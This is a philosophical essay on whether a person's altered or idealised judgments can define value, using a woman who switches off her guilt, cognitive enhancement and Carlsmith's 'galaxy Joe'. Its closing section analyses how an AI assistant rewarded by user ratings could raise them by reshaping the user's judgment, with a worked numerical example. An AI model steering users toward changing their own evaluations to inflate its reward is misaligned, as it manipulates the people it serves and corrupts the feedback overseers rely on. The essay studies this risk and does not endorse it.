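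Friday's Mara has lived both with guilt about her father and without it. Sobel traces a test of this kind to John Stuart Mill: if someone is fully acquainted with two options and, leaving morality aside, prefers one for its own sake, then that one is better for them. Mara appears to qualify. However, Sobel had earlier found a difficulty with full acquaintance. A person who has had many kisses can no longer experience one as somebody who had never been kissed would. Mara has a similar problem. She best remembers the part of guilt she wanted to get rid of, which is that it spoiled her evenings, but her father's situation no longer strikes her as it did when she felt guilty about it.

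Perhaps a verdict should count only when Mara's two selves agree. Vallentyne discusses a similar arrangement for groups of judges. If some approve of an act and others disapprove, it may be neither permissible nor impermissible, and he thinks such a middle category is acceptable in a theory as long as it is small. Mara's middle category wouldn't be small, because guilt affects her view of promises, work and most of her family. She also has to decide whether to visit on Saturday, even if her two selves disagree.

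### Fixing the standard to a date

The remaining candidate is an improved Mara, who is better informed or calmer. The philosopher David Lewis built such an improvement into his definition of value. In a paper from 1989, reprinted as Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, he proposed roughly that a thing is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. The definition leaves several questions open, including what counts as ideal and who "we" are. In Mara's case there is only one person, but it matters when we take her dispositions from:

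- *Moving standard:* a week is good if Mara, as she is when it ends, would value it under ideal conditions.
- *Anchored standard:* a week is good if Mara, as she was at four o'clock on Sunday before she used the device, would value it under ideal conditions.

On the moving standard, but not the anchored standard, the device can make a bad week good without changing anything else that happened in it. López de Sa calls these kinds of definition *flexible* and *rigid*, and he attributes the flexible account he favours mainly to Lewis.

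Vallentyne explains anchoring by comparing it to the word "water". People could first identify water as the clear liquid that they drink and that flows in rivers. That liquid turned out to be H2O, so a different clear liquid in another world's rivers would not be water. Anchoring uses Mara's feelings in the same way. Suppose that on Sunday she disapproves of any week in which she leaves her father alone without a good reason. Under the anchored standard, all such weeks are then bad, whatever she feels about them later. Her disapproval picked out a feature of the week, and from then on only that feature matters. Vallentyne concludes that such a standard is a form of objectivism, even though it originates in people's reactions.

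This result helps anyone who thinks that verdicts constitute value but doesn't want to say that Mara's device improved her week. Mara's verdict on Friday can now be mistaken, just as an ordinary watch can be wrong about the time. Vallentyne also thinks that people need two kinds of moral judgment, one based on the agent's own perspective and one based on the facts of the situation. Mara could then be sincere and even blameless on Friday, although her week was still bad.

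Lewis denied that, on his theory, different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he added that "it comes too close for comfort". Anchoring the standard to a date doesn't remove that discomfort, because someone still has to choose the date. If Mara had fixed her standard in early spring, soon after a visit, she might have minded a missed week much less. On Friday, she can use the same method to anchor a standard to that day, and by that standard the week was good. Any reason to prefer Sunday has to come from something about Mara on that day, such as the fact that she could still feel guilt, and not from the date itself. Anyone writing a formal objective for an AI meant to serve her would face the same choice of date.

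An anchored standard also preserves any mistakes in the values it was anchored to. In a lecture handout, *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) quotes Lewis as holding that values can't possibly differ from what we are disposed to value. She objects with the case of someone who cares about having very clean and neat surroundings but doubts that this is of great value. Lewis would want a more detailed story before he accepted it as a counterexample. But the case is familiar, and it suggests that people are already disposed to value some things whose value they doubt. If Mara were like this about her kitchen on Sunday, the standard might preserve her fussiness along with her loyalty. On a larger scale the result would be *lock-in*, in which later moral learning cannot correct the standard. If Britain had anchored its morality in 1750, many of its later arguments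 against slavery would have counted as drift.

The answer then depends on how much the phrase "under ideal conditions" can correct. Nolan (2021) reports in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis described his own position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Idealisation is one of these additions to subjectivism, and it is hard to say how it should work.

### Three ways to choose an ideal judge

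The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined idealisation in 2021, when a view based on it was roughly his best guess about the nature of value. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. He doesn't know that Doggo is a simple robot that feels nothing, and if he did, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way. In another, Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. Idealisation lets us call both of them mistaken by comparing them with improved versions of themselves, without appealing to any value that exists apart from people's attitudes.

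Enoch's watch analogy is an objection to this move. If Mara's verdicts constitute value, it is unclear why anyone should improve her before asking for them, just as nobody would need to charge a watch's battery if the time were whatever the watch showed. Enoch thinks philosophers who define value by desires face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to use people's actual desires, but the results are hopeless. Improved desires give better results, but the obvious reason for improving them is that unimproved desires might miss an independent truth, and these philosophers deny that there is one.

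Carlsmith asks which improvement to choose. Brainwashing and a blow to the head also produce a changed Mara with definite opinions, so something has to distinguish the ideal procedures from the rest.

One option is a privileged procedure, which applies to everybody whatever they think of it. Full information is the most plausible candidate, because someone who had it would have nothing more to learn from the world before deciding. It handles Alfred's case well. But Harriet may know everything about her colleague and still be conflicted, and if facts can't settle what she should want for its own sake, more facts won't help. The order in which people learn things may also matter. Carlsmith describes someone who meets Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads the Stoics because she loves them and starts spending time with libertarians. If that person had met someone else first, they might eventually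 have read all the same books and drawn other conclusions. A fully informed mind might also have to be so large that the original person couldn't understand it, like the enhanced self that Carlsmith calls "galaxy Joe". Other requirements, such as empathy or calmness, bring in value judgments, since somebody has to explain why it is better to decide calmly.

Even if Sunday's Mara and Friday's Mara had the same complete information about her father, the care home and the device, Sunday's Mara might still mind the missed visits while Friday's Mara might not. No fact about her father settles whether the ideal Mara has her guilt switched on, so someone would have to decide that.

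Another option is to use the procedure the person endorses. If Harriet wishes she were kinder, her ideal self is kinder. Carlsmith raises several difficulties. People may be torn about procedures too, and telling them to choose by the best procedure is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best one. It is also unclear why Harriet's wish to be rid of her spite should outrank the spite, since both are only desires. And if her opinion about the right procedure settles everything, that opinion can never be mistaken, yet some people would happily endorse a procedure that kept them ignorant for life. Mara's device makes this worse because it can also change her opinion of procedures. On Sunday she might trust what she thinks when she lies awake, and by Friday only what she thinks after a good night's sleep.

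Asking which procedure a person would endorse if they were idealised is circular unless we already know how to idealise them. *Self-ratification* avoids this circularity by counting a change as an improvement if the evaluator it produces approves of it. Carlsmith thinks this test is too easy to pass. Someone who could brainwash a person into wanting nothing but paperclips could probably also make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. That person would even have a reason to approve, since the process taught them to pursue what they now care about.

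On Friday, Mara approves of her own change in just this way. But if the device had doubled her guilt instead, by Friday she might have visited her father four times and been horrified that she ever thought one phone call a month was enough. She would approve of that change too, so she can't tell from her approval alone which setting was the improvement. Disapproval is more informative. If the person who was changed wants the change undone, like the patients on antidepressants who want their old feelings back, then the change has failed even the easiest test.

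Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years, taking each step only after another ten copies have thought about it for a thousand years. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, and compares the exercise to a contest to name the largest number.

Carlsmith considers the possibility that most reasonable procedures would agree in the end, or at least agree about enough. Hardly any improved version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. Where the procedures disagree, he thinks people have to choose, and that the choice partly creates their values. When a friend was upset that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self's authority. He recommends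 treating ideal selves as advisers. One reader replied that people who already have firm convictions might lose something worth fighting for if they defer to their ideal selves.

The advice suits someone whose faculties stay the same while they choose. On Sunday Mara can decide that Friday's Mara has no authority over her, but once she presses the switch, a different chooser takes over and can dismiss Sunday's Mara just as easily. According to Svavarsdóttir, people who wonder whether something has value may want to think and feel it through for themselves, in which case an oracle's answer would be as unwelcome as learning the murderer's name on the first page of a thriller. This gives a reason to think that something is missing from the second choice, because by Friday Mara can no longer do all of the feeling.

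### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel replies to Enoch that the purpose of idealising is to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, arrive equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. Nobody needs to know the winner in advance, and the test can even be double-blind. The precautions are useful because there are facts to get right about how each flavour tastes, but which flavour is best for the person can still depend entirely on which one they like.

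Sobel concludes that Enoch overlooked a kind of fact. Even if verdicts constituted value, a battery would be worth charging as long as it improved a person's grasp of the options. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture of something is not, in a sense, a desire for that thing. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. If she would lose the desire on learning what the marriage would be like, she never quite wanted that marriage.

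This helps with Mara's choice on Sunday. She pictures quiet evenings and a clear head. An accurate forecast would also include Thursday, when the care home calls and she doesn't answer because she is watching something. If seeing that would make her put the device back in its drawer, then she wanted the quiet evenings, not the week she got. She would then have a good reason to distrust her choice, even without relying on a theory of objective value.

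However, the test's precautions only control what reaches the taster's tongue. They don't tell us what to do if somebody alters the tongue itself. Mara on Friday might say that guilt was like the toothpaste, because it made everything seem worse, while her sister might say that it was part of the faculty Mara judges with, like the tongue. They could agree about every detail of the week and still disagree about this. So Sobel gives a good reason to inform the judge, but he doesn't tell us which emotions the informed judge should have. His argument also concerns only what is good for the person herself. Even if the week was good for Mara, we would still have to consider how it affected her father.

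*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a rejoinder, again took up the fact that theories of this kind rarely count all of people's actual responses and instead privilege some. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have failed to recognise that it can play very different roles. Mara's case supports that complaint, since correcting her information and choosing her emotions are different tasks, and a reason for one may not be a reason for the other.

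### Two tests and four changes

If there is no agreed judge, it may be easier to examine the change itself. Carlsmith considers whether the method would have worked with any content. If a speaker could persuade an audience of anything, his success with one claim is weak evidence for that claim. Whether a person endorses the change both before and after it also seems relevant.

Two of Carlsmith's examples are good test cases. One is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. The other is a machine that produces such bliss that people who spend time in it come to regard that bliss as the highest good. The table compares both with Mara's switch and a drug that cures severe depression.

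| Change | Would the method work for other content? | Earlier self | Later self |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression cured by a drug | Yes, whatever the person feels hopeless about | Often agrees, sometimes refuses | Usually approves |
| Guilt switched off | Yes, whether the guilt is deserved or not | Wants relief, may reject the later verdicts | Approves |
| Novel that makes readers egoists | Probably not | An altruist objects | Approves |
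| Bliss machine | Probably | Objects if other things matter more | Approves |

The cure fails the test of content and the novel passes it, though an altruist would welcome the cure and dread the novel. Carlsmith notices that the test has limits. People become attached to whichever town and family they happen to grow up in, and few would call those attachments illegitimate. Some harmful ideas, meanwhile, may work only because of their content. The usual reason for distrusting an all-purpose persuader, that his success has nothing to do with the truth, is also harder to apply if there is no independent truth about value.

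The result also depends on how one describes the method. This book might not make anyone a monk, but its author might be able to write another that would, in which case the reader was unknowingly dealing with an all-purpose persuader.

Requiring both selves to agree rules out the novel, because the altruist who opens it doesn't want to become an egoist. But it would also rule out a novel that cured a reader of a prejudice, if the reader objected beforehand. Letting earlier selves veto any change would block much moral learning. Agreement also doesn't protect Mara much, because she pressed the switch herself. She agreed to the relief on Sunday, which isn't the same as agreeing with everything she would think on Friday. A stricter test could require her to receive Sobel's accurate forecast first and to approve of the later verdicts as well as the relief. If she still pressed the switch, both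 selves would have endorsed the change, and anyone who objected would have to appeal to her father's interests or to a value that doesn't depend on her.

The bliss machine is a difficult case for Sobel because its users know what the experience is like, so they seem better informed than people outside. As Sobel notes, "Try it, you might like it" is a fair thing to tell a child about a new ice cream, but a seller of bliss machines would say the same. The experience both teaches people about the machine and changes their preferences. Carlsmith adds that the machine's reward need not differ in kind from the rewards of travel, good food or love, so it is hard to dismiss the machine without dismissing those. The ice-cream procedure suggests a partial remedy, letting the effect wear off before asking people for their verdict. People who still put bliss above everything else several months after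 leaving would be more convincing than people who say so with the machine running, though they might not be fully convincing, since some cravings last for years.

Cured depression is the hardest case for anyone who wants to trust the earlier self. Imagine a man who has stopped seeing his friends. He thinks that they are relieved to be rid of him, that nothing is worth the effort, and that he doesn't deserve treatment. His family persuades him to take a drug anyway. Ten weeks later he is playing cards on Thursdays and is glad they insisted. He now approves of a treatment he had objected to, and it was the drug that changed his mind, not an argument. By those measures his cure looks worse than Mara's switch, which she at least chose. Yet almost everyone would side with the recovered man, and an anchored standard that he fixed during the worst week of his illness would count his recovery as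 a loss.

His gratitude can't be the reason for siding with him, because Mara is grateful too. One better reason is that some of his beliefs while depressed were false, as he learned when his friends were delighted to see him. Another is that before the illness he liked cards and would have wanted the treatment. The rule "trust the earlier self" doesn't specify how early, and his self before the illness agrees with his self after it. But neither reason covers everyone. A person who has been depressed since childhood has no such earlier self, and some depressed people may predict events accurately but not care about them.

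The cure also changed what the man's feelings responded to. Vallentyne notes that reactions can settle what is wrong only if they are responses to the act in question, and not random or caused merely by the surroundings. When the man was depressed, a friendly letter and an unfriendly one left him equally hopeless. After the cure, the friendly letter cheers him up and the unfriendly one annoys him. Mara has changed in the opposite direction. On Sunday, news that her father was happy would have eased her guilt, and news that he was asking for her would have sharpened it. On Friday, either message leaves her free of guilt. This gives some further reason to prefer Sunday's Mara to Friday's and the recovered man to the depressed one, and it doesn't depend on who came first. It also doesn't require an independent truth about value, since a change in the father's circumstances is an ordinary fact.

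It can't settle everything. The egoist may follow events as closely as the altruist did but care about different ones. Jealousy also responds to events, sometimes very precisely, but few people who lost it would want it back. And Mara's guilt might be more like the man's despair than she thinks. If the nurse told her that her father was content and had asked the family to stop fretting, and she still lay awake as before, she would have a reason to give Friday's verdict more weight.

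## Cognitive enhancement and the judge whom the original cannot follow

Suppose Mara's device also has a setting that sharpens memory and reasoning, and she uses it instead of changing her guilt. This looks like the safest modification, because it removes mistakes nobody wants to make. For a year Mara has believed that her visits tire her father. With the setting on, she remembers that he always sounded livelier on the phone the day after a visit, and realises that the nurse who mentioned his tiredness was talking about his new tablets. She goes to see him on Saturday. Her earlier self would agree with this at once, because she always wanted him to be well and was only wrong about how to help.

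### Better means and new ends

Here clearer thinking corrected Mara's belief about *means* but didn't change her *ends*, the things she wants for their own sake. Now suppose she keeps the setting on for a year. She can predict most of what her father will say, and she finds the visits dull. She has also fallen in love with a branch of geometry that she couldn't have understood before, and she would rather spend her Saturdays on it. This time her ends have changed, although nothing she has learned shows that she was wrong to enjoy her father's company.

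Many cases lie in between. Carlsmith's Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she pays $10 each time to swap her ticket for one she prefers, three swaps cost her $30 and leave her with the ticket she started with. A cleverer Francene would notice this and stop. She could work out by logic that at least one of the three preferences has to go, but not which one, so better reasoning would force her to make a choice about ends. Of Carlsmith's eight examples of people whom idealisation seems to correct, he counts only Alfred, who mistook a robot for a puppy, as a straightforward mistake about means.

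The argument that enhanced thinking is safe relies on cases like the father's tablets. It doesn't cover everything Mara might come to want after a year.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar judges enhancements by their size. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement*, he defines *moderate enhancement* as improving abilities "to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". *Radical enhancement* takes them far beyond those levels, as when someone runs a marathon in fifteen minutes, lives for a thousand years or thinks a thousand times faster. Agar accepts some moderate enhancement but rejects the radical kind.

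One of Agar's main arguments, as Brennan (2023) summarises it in *Weak transhumanism*, is that radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant and would tend to forget them, which would threaten their identity. Agar gives the example of a chess player with a brain chip running Deep Blue, the computer that beat the champion Garry Kasparov and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. The player could compete with Deep Blue but would miss the experience of developing a talent over many years. Agar also worries that unenhanced scientists would have to accept theories they couldn't understand, and that beings of higher moral status might treat ordinary people as people now treat laboratory animals.

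The reviewer finds much of this speculative, and replies that descendants too brilliant for our mathematics could presumably find harder problems. That is a good answer to the worry about boredom, but it doesn't address Mara, who has her geometry to occupy her and has lost interest in her father. The reviewer also points out that southern segregationists in the 1960s thought civil rights campaigners threatened their fundamental values, and wonders whether Agar is in a comparable position. People who judge every change by their present values will sometimes defend bad ones, so Agar has to say when a later judge's view should be considered.

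He does so in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014). Responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, even if the child argues well, because the future adult will be better informed and may reject the choice. Most children also want to grow up. In the same way, adults who expect radical enhancement should judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves will know. Adults who don't expect it may ignore an enhanced judge who calls their love for a spouse or for Jane Austen's novels worthless.

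This rule doesn't help Mara decide whether to turn the setting up, because it makes the enhanced Mara's authority depend on whether Mara is going to become her. Agar would tell her to decide by her present values. He doesn't claim that posthumans would be worse than us. He thinks there is nothing objectively inferior about being a chimpanzee either, but his own values give him good reason not to become one.

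### Many moderate steps

Brennan replies that moderate steps could reach the same point. One generation improves its memory a little, the new level becomes normal, and a later generation takes another small step. Eventually people would have abilities that look radical from today's viewpoint, though nobody had made a radical change.

Brennan adds conditions to protect each person. An enhancement must be moderate relative to that person's own baseline, measured at age two or later. Some improvements must therefore come before birth or in early childhood, when a person has few values or lasting memories to lose. Each generation would have a say in whether to continue, and society should stop if the only next step available were a radical one.

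Danaher had also asked Agar why the transition couldn't be gradual. Agar answered that sudden dementia is more frightening than gradual dementia, but people have reason to prevent both. The comparison shows that making a change gradual doesn't make its result good, but it doesn't show that the result of enhancement is bad, since dementia destroys abilities and enhancement adds them.

English-speaking parents and children have always understood each other's language, yet few people today can read *Beowulf* in the original. Each generation might likewise understand the next one's reasons, although the first would have no chance of understanding the last. Suppose each could appreciate 95% of what the next one cared about, and the losses compounded. After fourteen steps, the first generation could appreciate about half of what its descendants cared about, and after forty-five, about a tenth.

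Small steps therefore have an advantage over a leap, because at each step people with the old faculties can question people with the new ones and follow most of the answers. But this doesn't give the last generation authority over the first one's values. Every vote after the first relies on values that earlier steps helped to form, much as each later Gandhi chose his next pill with values that earlier pills had changed. Also, with Brennan's timing, each step changes infants most, and an infant has no earlier verdict to compare with the later one.

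People with dementia usually have relatives who remember what they were like. If a whole society changes together, no unchanged person is left to do this. Some communities might refuse every enhancement, much as the Amish refuse much modern technology. Brennan treats them as a difficulty for the plan because they would fall far behind. But they could also be useful witnesses, who might notice, for example, that everyone else had stopped visiting their parents. After enough steps of enhancement, though, they might not understand the enhanced people's explanation.

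### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

In a thought experiment, Carlsmith imagines the end of such a process: a version of himself, called galaxy Joe, with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world where light bounces in complex patterns off tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal. He says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz, but when Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

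On one reading, galaxy Joe has gained insight. A small child can't see why adults would sit talking for three hours after the food is gone, but the pleasure is real, and Carlsmith may be in the child's position. On the other reading, galaxy Joe's values have drifted, and he is now a stranger who started out as Carlsmith. Both readings predict that Carlsmith would agree with him after the same enhancement, so that agreement can't show which reading is correct.

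Galaxy Joe could prove his intelligence with theorems and accurate forecasts, but a mind that reasons very well might still want almost anything. His goals would be easier to check if they were written down in one place. Carlsmith contrasts humans with an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot. They could make the robot smarter and then look in the slot to see whether its goal had changed. Human values can't be checked this way because they are mixed up with beliefs and habits.

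Carlsmith could still get some weaker evidence by asking galaxy Joe about choices that both of them understand, such as whether happy puppies are better than miserable ones when nothing else is at stake. If galaxy Joe no longer cared, that would strongly suggest drift. If he still cared and only thought that the mirrors mattered more, he would at least have kept what Carlsmith values now.

Carlsmith could also compare several galaxy Joes who had learned everything in different orders. If each wanted a different incomprehensible world, their preferences would look like accidents of their education. Agreement would be better evidence of insight, but it wouldn't be conclusive. Carlsmith worries that an idea could be so infectious that every Joe would adopt it during enhancement, however careful he was.

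Comparing enhanced versions of different minds would help with this. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding to put down a dog should consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog. Suppose the enhanced dog and an enhanced Carlsmith both wanted the mirrors. If verdicts track value, their agreement would be impressive evidence that the mirrors are valuable, because two very different minds would have found the same thing. If Carlsmith's own values set the standard, their agreement would count against the mirrors, because the preference would seem to come from the enhancement rather than from anything in Carlsmith.

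If verdicts constitute value, these tests might not settle the matter, and Carlsmith would have to choose. He trusts his idealised selves less as they become stranger. He has more trust in an imaginary ghost of himself who can go anywhere in space and time but isn't much cleverer than he is. The ghost could have told Alfred that his puppy was a robot, and Alfred would have understood.

### Whether one mind can compare every life

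Many philosophers have used less extreme versions of galaxy Joe to define what is good for a person. They usually ask what a fully informed self would advise, not what it would want for itself. crazy88 and a co-author explain why with the example of someone who wants to see a film. That person has good reason to look up the times, but their fully informed self wouldn't want to, because it would already know them.

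Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. Suppose an adviser has to compare a life of constant travel with the life of a villager who never wonders about the world outside the village. If some lives can be judged only by living them, the adviser must live both, and the first life will affect how the adviser experiences the second, just as earlier kisses affect how someone experiences a later one.

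Sobel considers wiping the adviser's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. The problem then arises at the final judgment, because someone who suddenly remembers hundreds of lives may not feel about the village as the villager did. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Or the adviser might see an ordinary life as most of us would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. One commenter thought the adviser would obviously recommend raising the person to the adviser's level. That is kinder, but it raises Mara's question again of whether she should want to become someone else.

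The philosopher Connie Rosati raised related objections in a 1995 paper. Norlin's (1995) review of it describes a person who freely points out friends' faults. An adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts the friends, but if the person lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move them. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

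Rosati also doubts that one adviser could compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate each life fully, the adviser would have to become a different sort of person, and someone who could change that completely might have no character of their own on which to base a preference. The same problem arises in comparing Mara's life with guilt to her life without it. An adviser would misjudge the quiet evenings if they felt guilty throughout, and the missed visits if they never felt guilty.

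Norlin notes that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options. An adviser limited to what the person is capable of knowing might escape them. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer gwern's outline of Sobel's argument, similarly questions the assumption that the judge must never err, since ordinary judges err and are still useful. One reader had no trouble comparing a day spent reading a good book with a day spent being beaten up by baboons.

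Another reply replaces the single judge with a committee. In the form that crazy88 and the co-author discuss, many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, vote and bargain with one another. Members don't need to forget anything, but none of them has lived all the lives, so some may misjudge what they haven't experienced. The choice of members also matters, because a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad" if most paths lead to insanity.

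These replies save the idea of a better-informed adviser for many everyday decisions. They don't provide a judge for Mara's case, because a committee of guilty and guiltless Maras would still need to decide how many seats each side should have.

### Mill's judges who know both pleasures

Mill's test trusts the preference of people who know both options, and it has the merit of needing only ordinary people. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he applied it to pleasures, ranking highest the one that all or almost all such people prefer. He argued that a fool who disagrees with Socrates knows only one side of the question, while Socrates knows both. Galaxy Joe could likewise claim to know both sides and say that Carlsmith knows only one.

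Experience of both sides isn't enough, however. In a discussion of crazy88 and a co-author's essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines himself as a heroin addict who thinks heroin is a great idea. The addict has lived both with and without the drug, yet Yudkowsky doesn't want the addict's opinion to count as a reason to give him heroin. Agar's example of a transformed judge comes from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping humans. The victims keep all their memories and feel that life is enormously better, but they can no longer love.

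Mill's answer to such cases was that people who gave up higher pleasures for lower ones had usually lost the capacity for the higher ones. He doubted that anyone equally susceptible to both had ever calmly preferred the lower. On this stricter test, a judge must still be able to feel both kinds of pleasure. The film's victims fail it because they remember love but can't feel it, and the addict probably fails it too.

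But the stricter test can also disqualify the enhanced. Socrates may no longer be able to enjoy a silly joke as the fool does, and galaxy Joe may remember playing with puppies much as an adult remembers playing with bricks. After a year with the sharper setting, Mara knows both geometry and her father's conversation, but the enhancement has spoiled the conversation for her. Her earlier self enjoyed the conversation but couldn't follow the geometry, so neither version of her is a competent judge.

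Mill's test therefore works best where people can still enjoy both kinds of pleasure. Someone whose memory improves slightly may be able to follow a long Russian novel and still enjoy a thriller, so their preference between the two is worth hearing. This supports Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement, although the test depends on which pleasures the person has lost rather than how much ability they have gained.

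### What present drugs and devices do

No drug or device gives anyone abilities close to these. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined 47 studies of three stimulants in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. The stimulants were modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) and d-amphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

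The effect size in the table is the difference between average scores on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The last column translates the effect size, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Drug and ability | Effect size | Share of placebo scores below the average score on the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modafinil, overall | 0.12 | 55% |
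| Modafinil, updating memory | 0.28 | 61% |
| Methylphenidate, overall | 0.21 | 58% |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 | 67% |
| Methylphenidate, sustained attention | 0.42 | 66% |
| Methylphenidate, inhibitory control | 0.27 | 61% |
| D-amphetamine, overall | No effect found | About 50% |

With no drug effect, the last column would be 50%. These are moderate enhancements at most, and the figures are for a single dose or the first day of a course, mostly in people in their twenties. Roberts and colleagues left out 22 papers because they couldn't get the necessary data, and including them could have moved the averages either way.

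*Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) combined 48 studies with a total of 1,409 participants and also found small improvements. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites a much larger effect of 1.4 for methylphenidate from an older analysis, but concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil work no better than computer training, exercise and sleep.

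Simple laboratory tests may even overstate the drugs' benefits. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave people the knapsack problem, in which they choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. On each of the three stimulants, participants spent more time and took more steps than on a placebo, but chose a less valuable set of items. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, apparently because they searched more randomly.

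The evidence for electrical stimulation through the scalp is less certain. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, describe its added value for healthy adults' working memory as unclear. It can also involve the kind of trade-off that Bakker's Augmentation Paradox predicts. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* reports an experiment in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic, while stimulating another area did the reverse.

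Even these weak enhancers affect more than thinking. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports a trial in which the drug had no effect on cognition, but participants felt better. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* describes research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. A student who takes it to finish a problem sheet may therefore come to like the problems, at least while the drug is active.

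## How an AI that serves human verdicts could dissolve them

Suppose a university paid a bonus to tutors whose students enjoyed their problem sheets. A tutor could earn it by writing better problems or by handing out a pill that made students enjoy the same problems, and the pill would take less time. An AI that works for people's good opinion could likewise either improve what they are judging or change how they judge it.

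### Two ways to raise a rating

Developers can't write down everything they want from an AI, so they often rely on human judgments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common method for chatbots. Developers train a second program, a *preference model*, to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with it. Most of the data behind such models records what people like in the short term, which may differ from what is good for them in the long term.

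Imagine a simpler scheme for Mara. Every Friday she rates her week out of 10, and her AI assistant's score is the sum of her ratings. Each rating depends on the week and on the judge. If *w* is the week and *J* is the judge, the rating is *J*(*w*). The assistant can raise it by improving *w* or by changing *J*, and the second could happen like this:

1. Mara tells the assistant that thinking about her father spoils her evenings, and asks for help.
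2. The assistant looks for whatever has raised ratings in similar cases. The guilt switch has a better record than visits to a parent.
3. It mentions the switch, and she presses it.
4. On Friday, Mara rates the week without her guilt, and the rating is high.
5. The high rating makes the assistant more likely to suggest the switch again.

The assistant can do this without malice or any plan to change anyone. It doesn't even have to distinguish changing the week from changing the person who judges it, since trial and error would lead it to the switch anyway. A company could get the same result by testing two versions of an assistant on its customers and keeping the one with the higher ratings. A rule against altering people without their consent wouldn't help, because Mara asked for relief and pressed the switch herself.

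The switch also affects what the assistant does afterwards. While Mara felt guilty, a visit to her father could turn a bad week into a good one, so the assistant had a reason to arrange visits. A missed visit no longer lowers her rating, so that reason is gone. She still gives a verdict every Friday, but it no longer carries the information about her father that it used to.

### An invented example with two judges

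Suppose Mara rates the assistant's ordinary help 7 in every period. If the assistant offers a modification instead, she rates the first period 4 while she gets used to it, then rates every later period 10. Over ten periods, her ratings total 70 for ordinary help and 94 for the modification.

The table adds two totals that the assistant never receives, because they come from asking each judge about the other one's life:

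| Life over ten periods | Original evaluator's ratings | Modified evaluator's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary help | 7 each, 70 in all | 5 each, 50 in all |
| Modification | 4, then 2 each, 22 in all | 4, then 10 each, 94 in all |

The original Mara rates the ordinary life 70 and the modified life 22, while the modified Mara rates them 50 and 94. In either life, the Mara who prefers it gives nearly all the ratings, so the assistant's score never reflects their disagreement. The modification raises that score by 24 points, although the original Mara would have called it a loss of 48.

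The assistant's choice depends on how far ahead it looks. Over *n* periods, ordinary help earns 7*n* and the modification earns 4 + 10(*n* − 1), or 10*n* − 6. The two tie at 14 after two periods, and the modification then pulls ahead by 3 points a period. An assistant that cared only about the current period would choose ordinary help. If it looked ahead indefinitely but gave each period a fraction *d* of the weight of the one before, the two would tie at *d* = 0.5, and it would offer the modification for any larger *d*.

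Building short-sighted assistants therefore gives partial protection. It works here only because the first period is unpleasant. Mara's guilt switch feels good on the first evening, so an assistant that considered nothing beyond Friday would still have reason to suggest it.

The modified Mara has reversed her ranking of the two lives, which more generous marking would not explain. If she had only added 3 to every rating, the assistant's score would still have risen, but she would have agreed with her original self about which life was better. She would also have given the ordinary life a 10, and in the example she gives it a 5. Generous marking would cause a different problem, because an assistant gains nothing by helping a user who already rates every week at 10.

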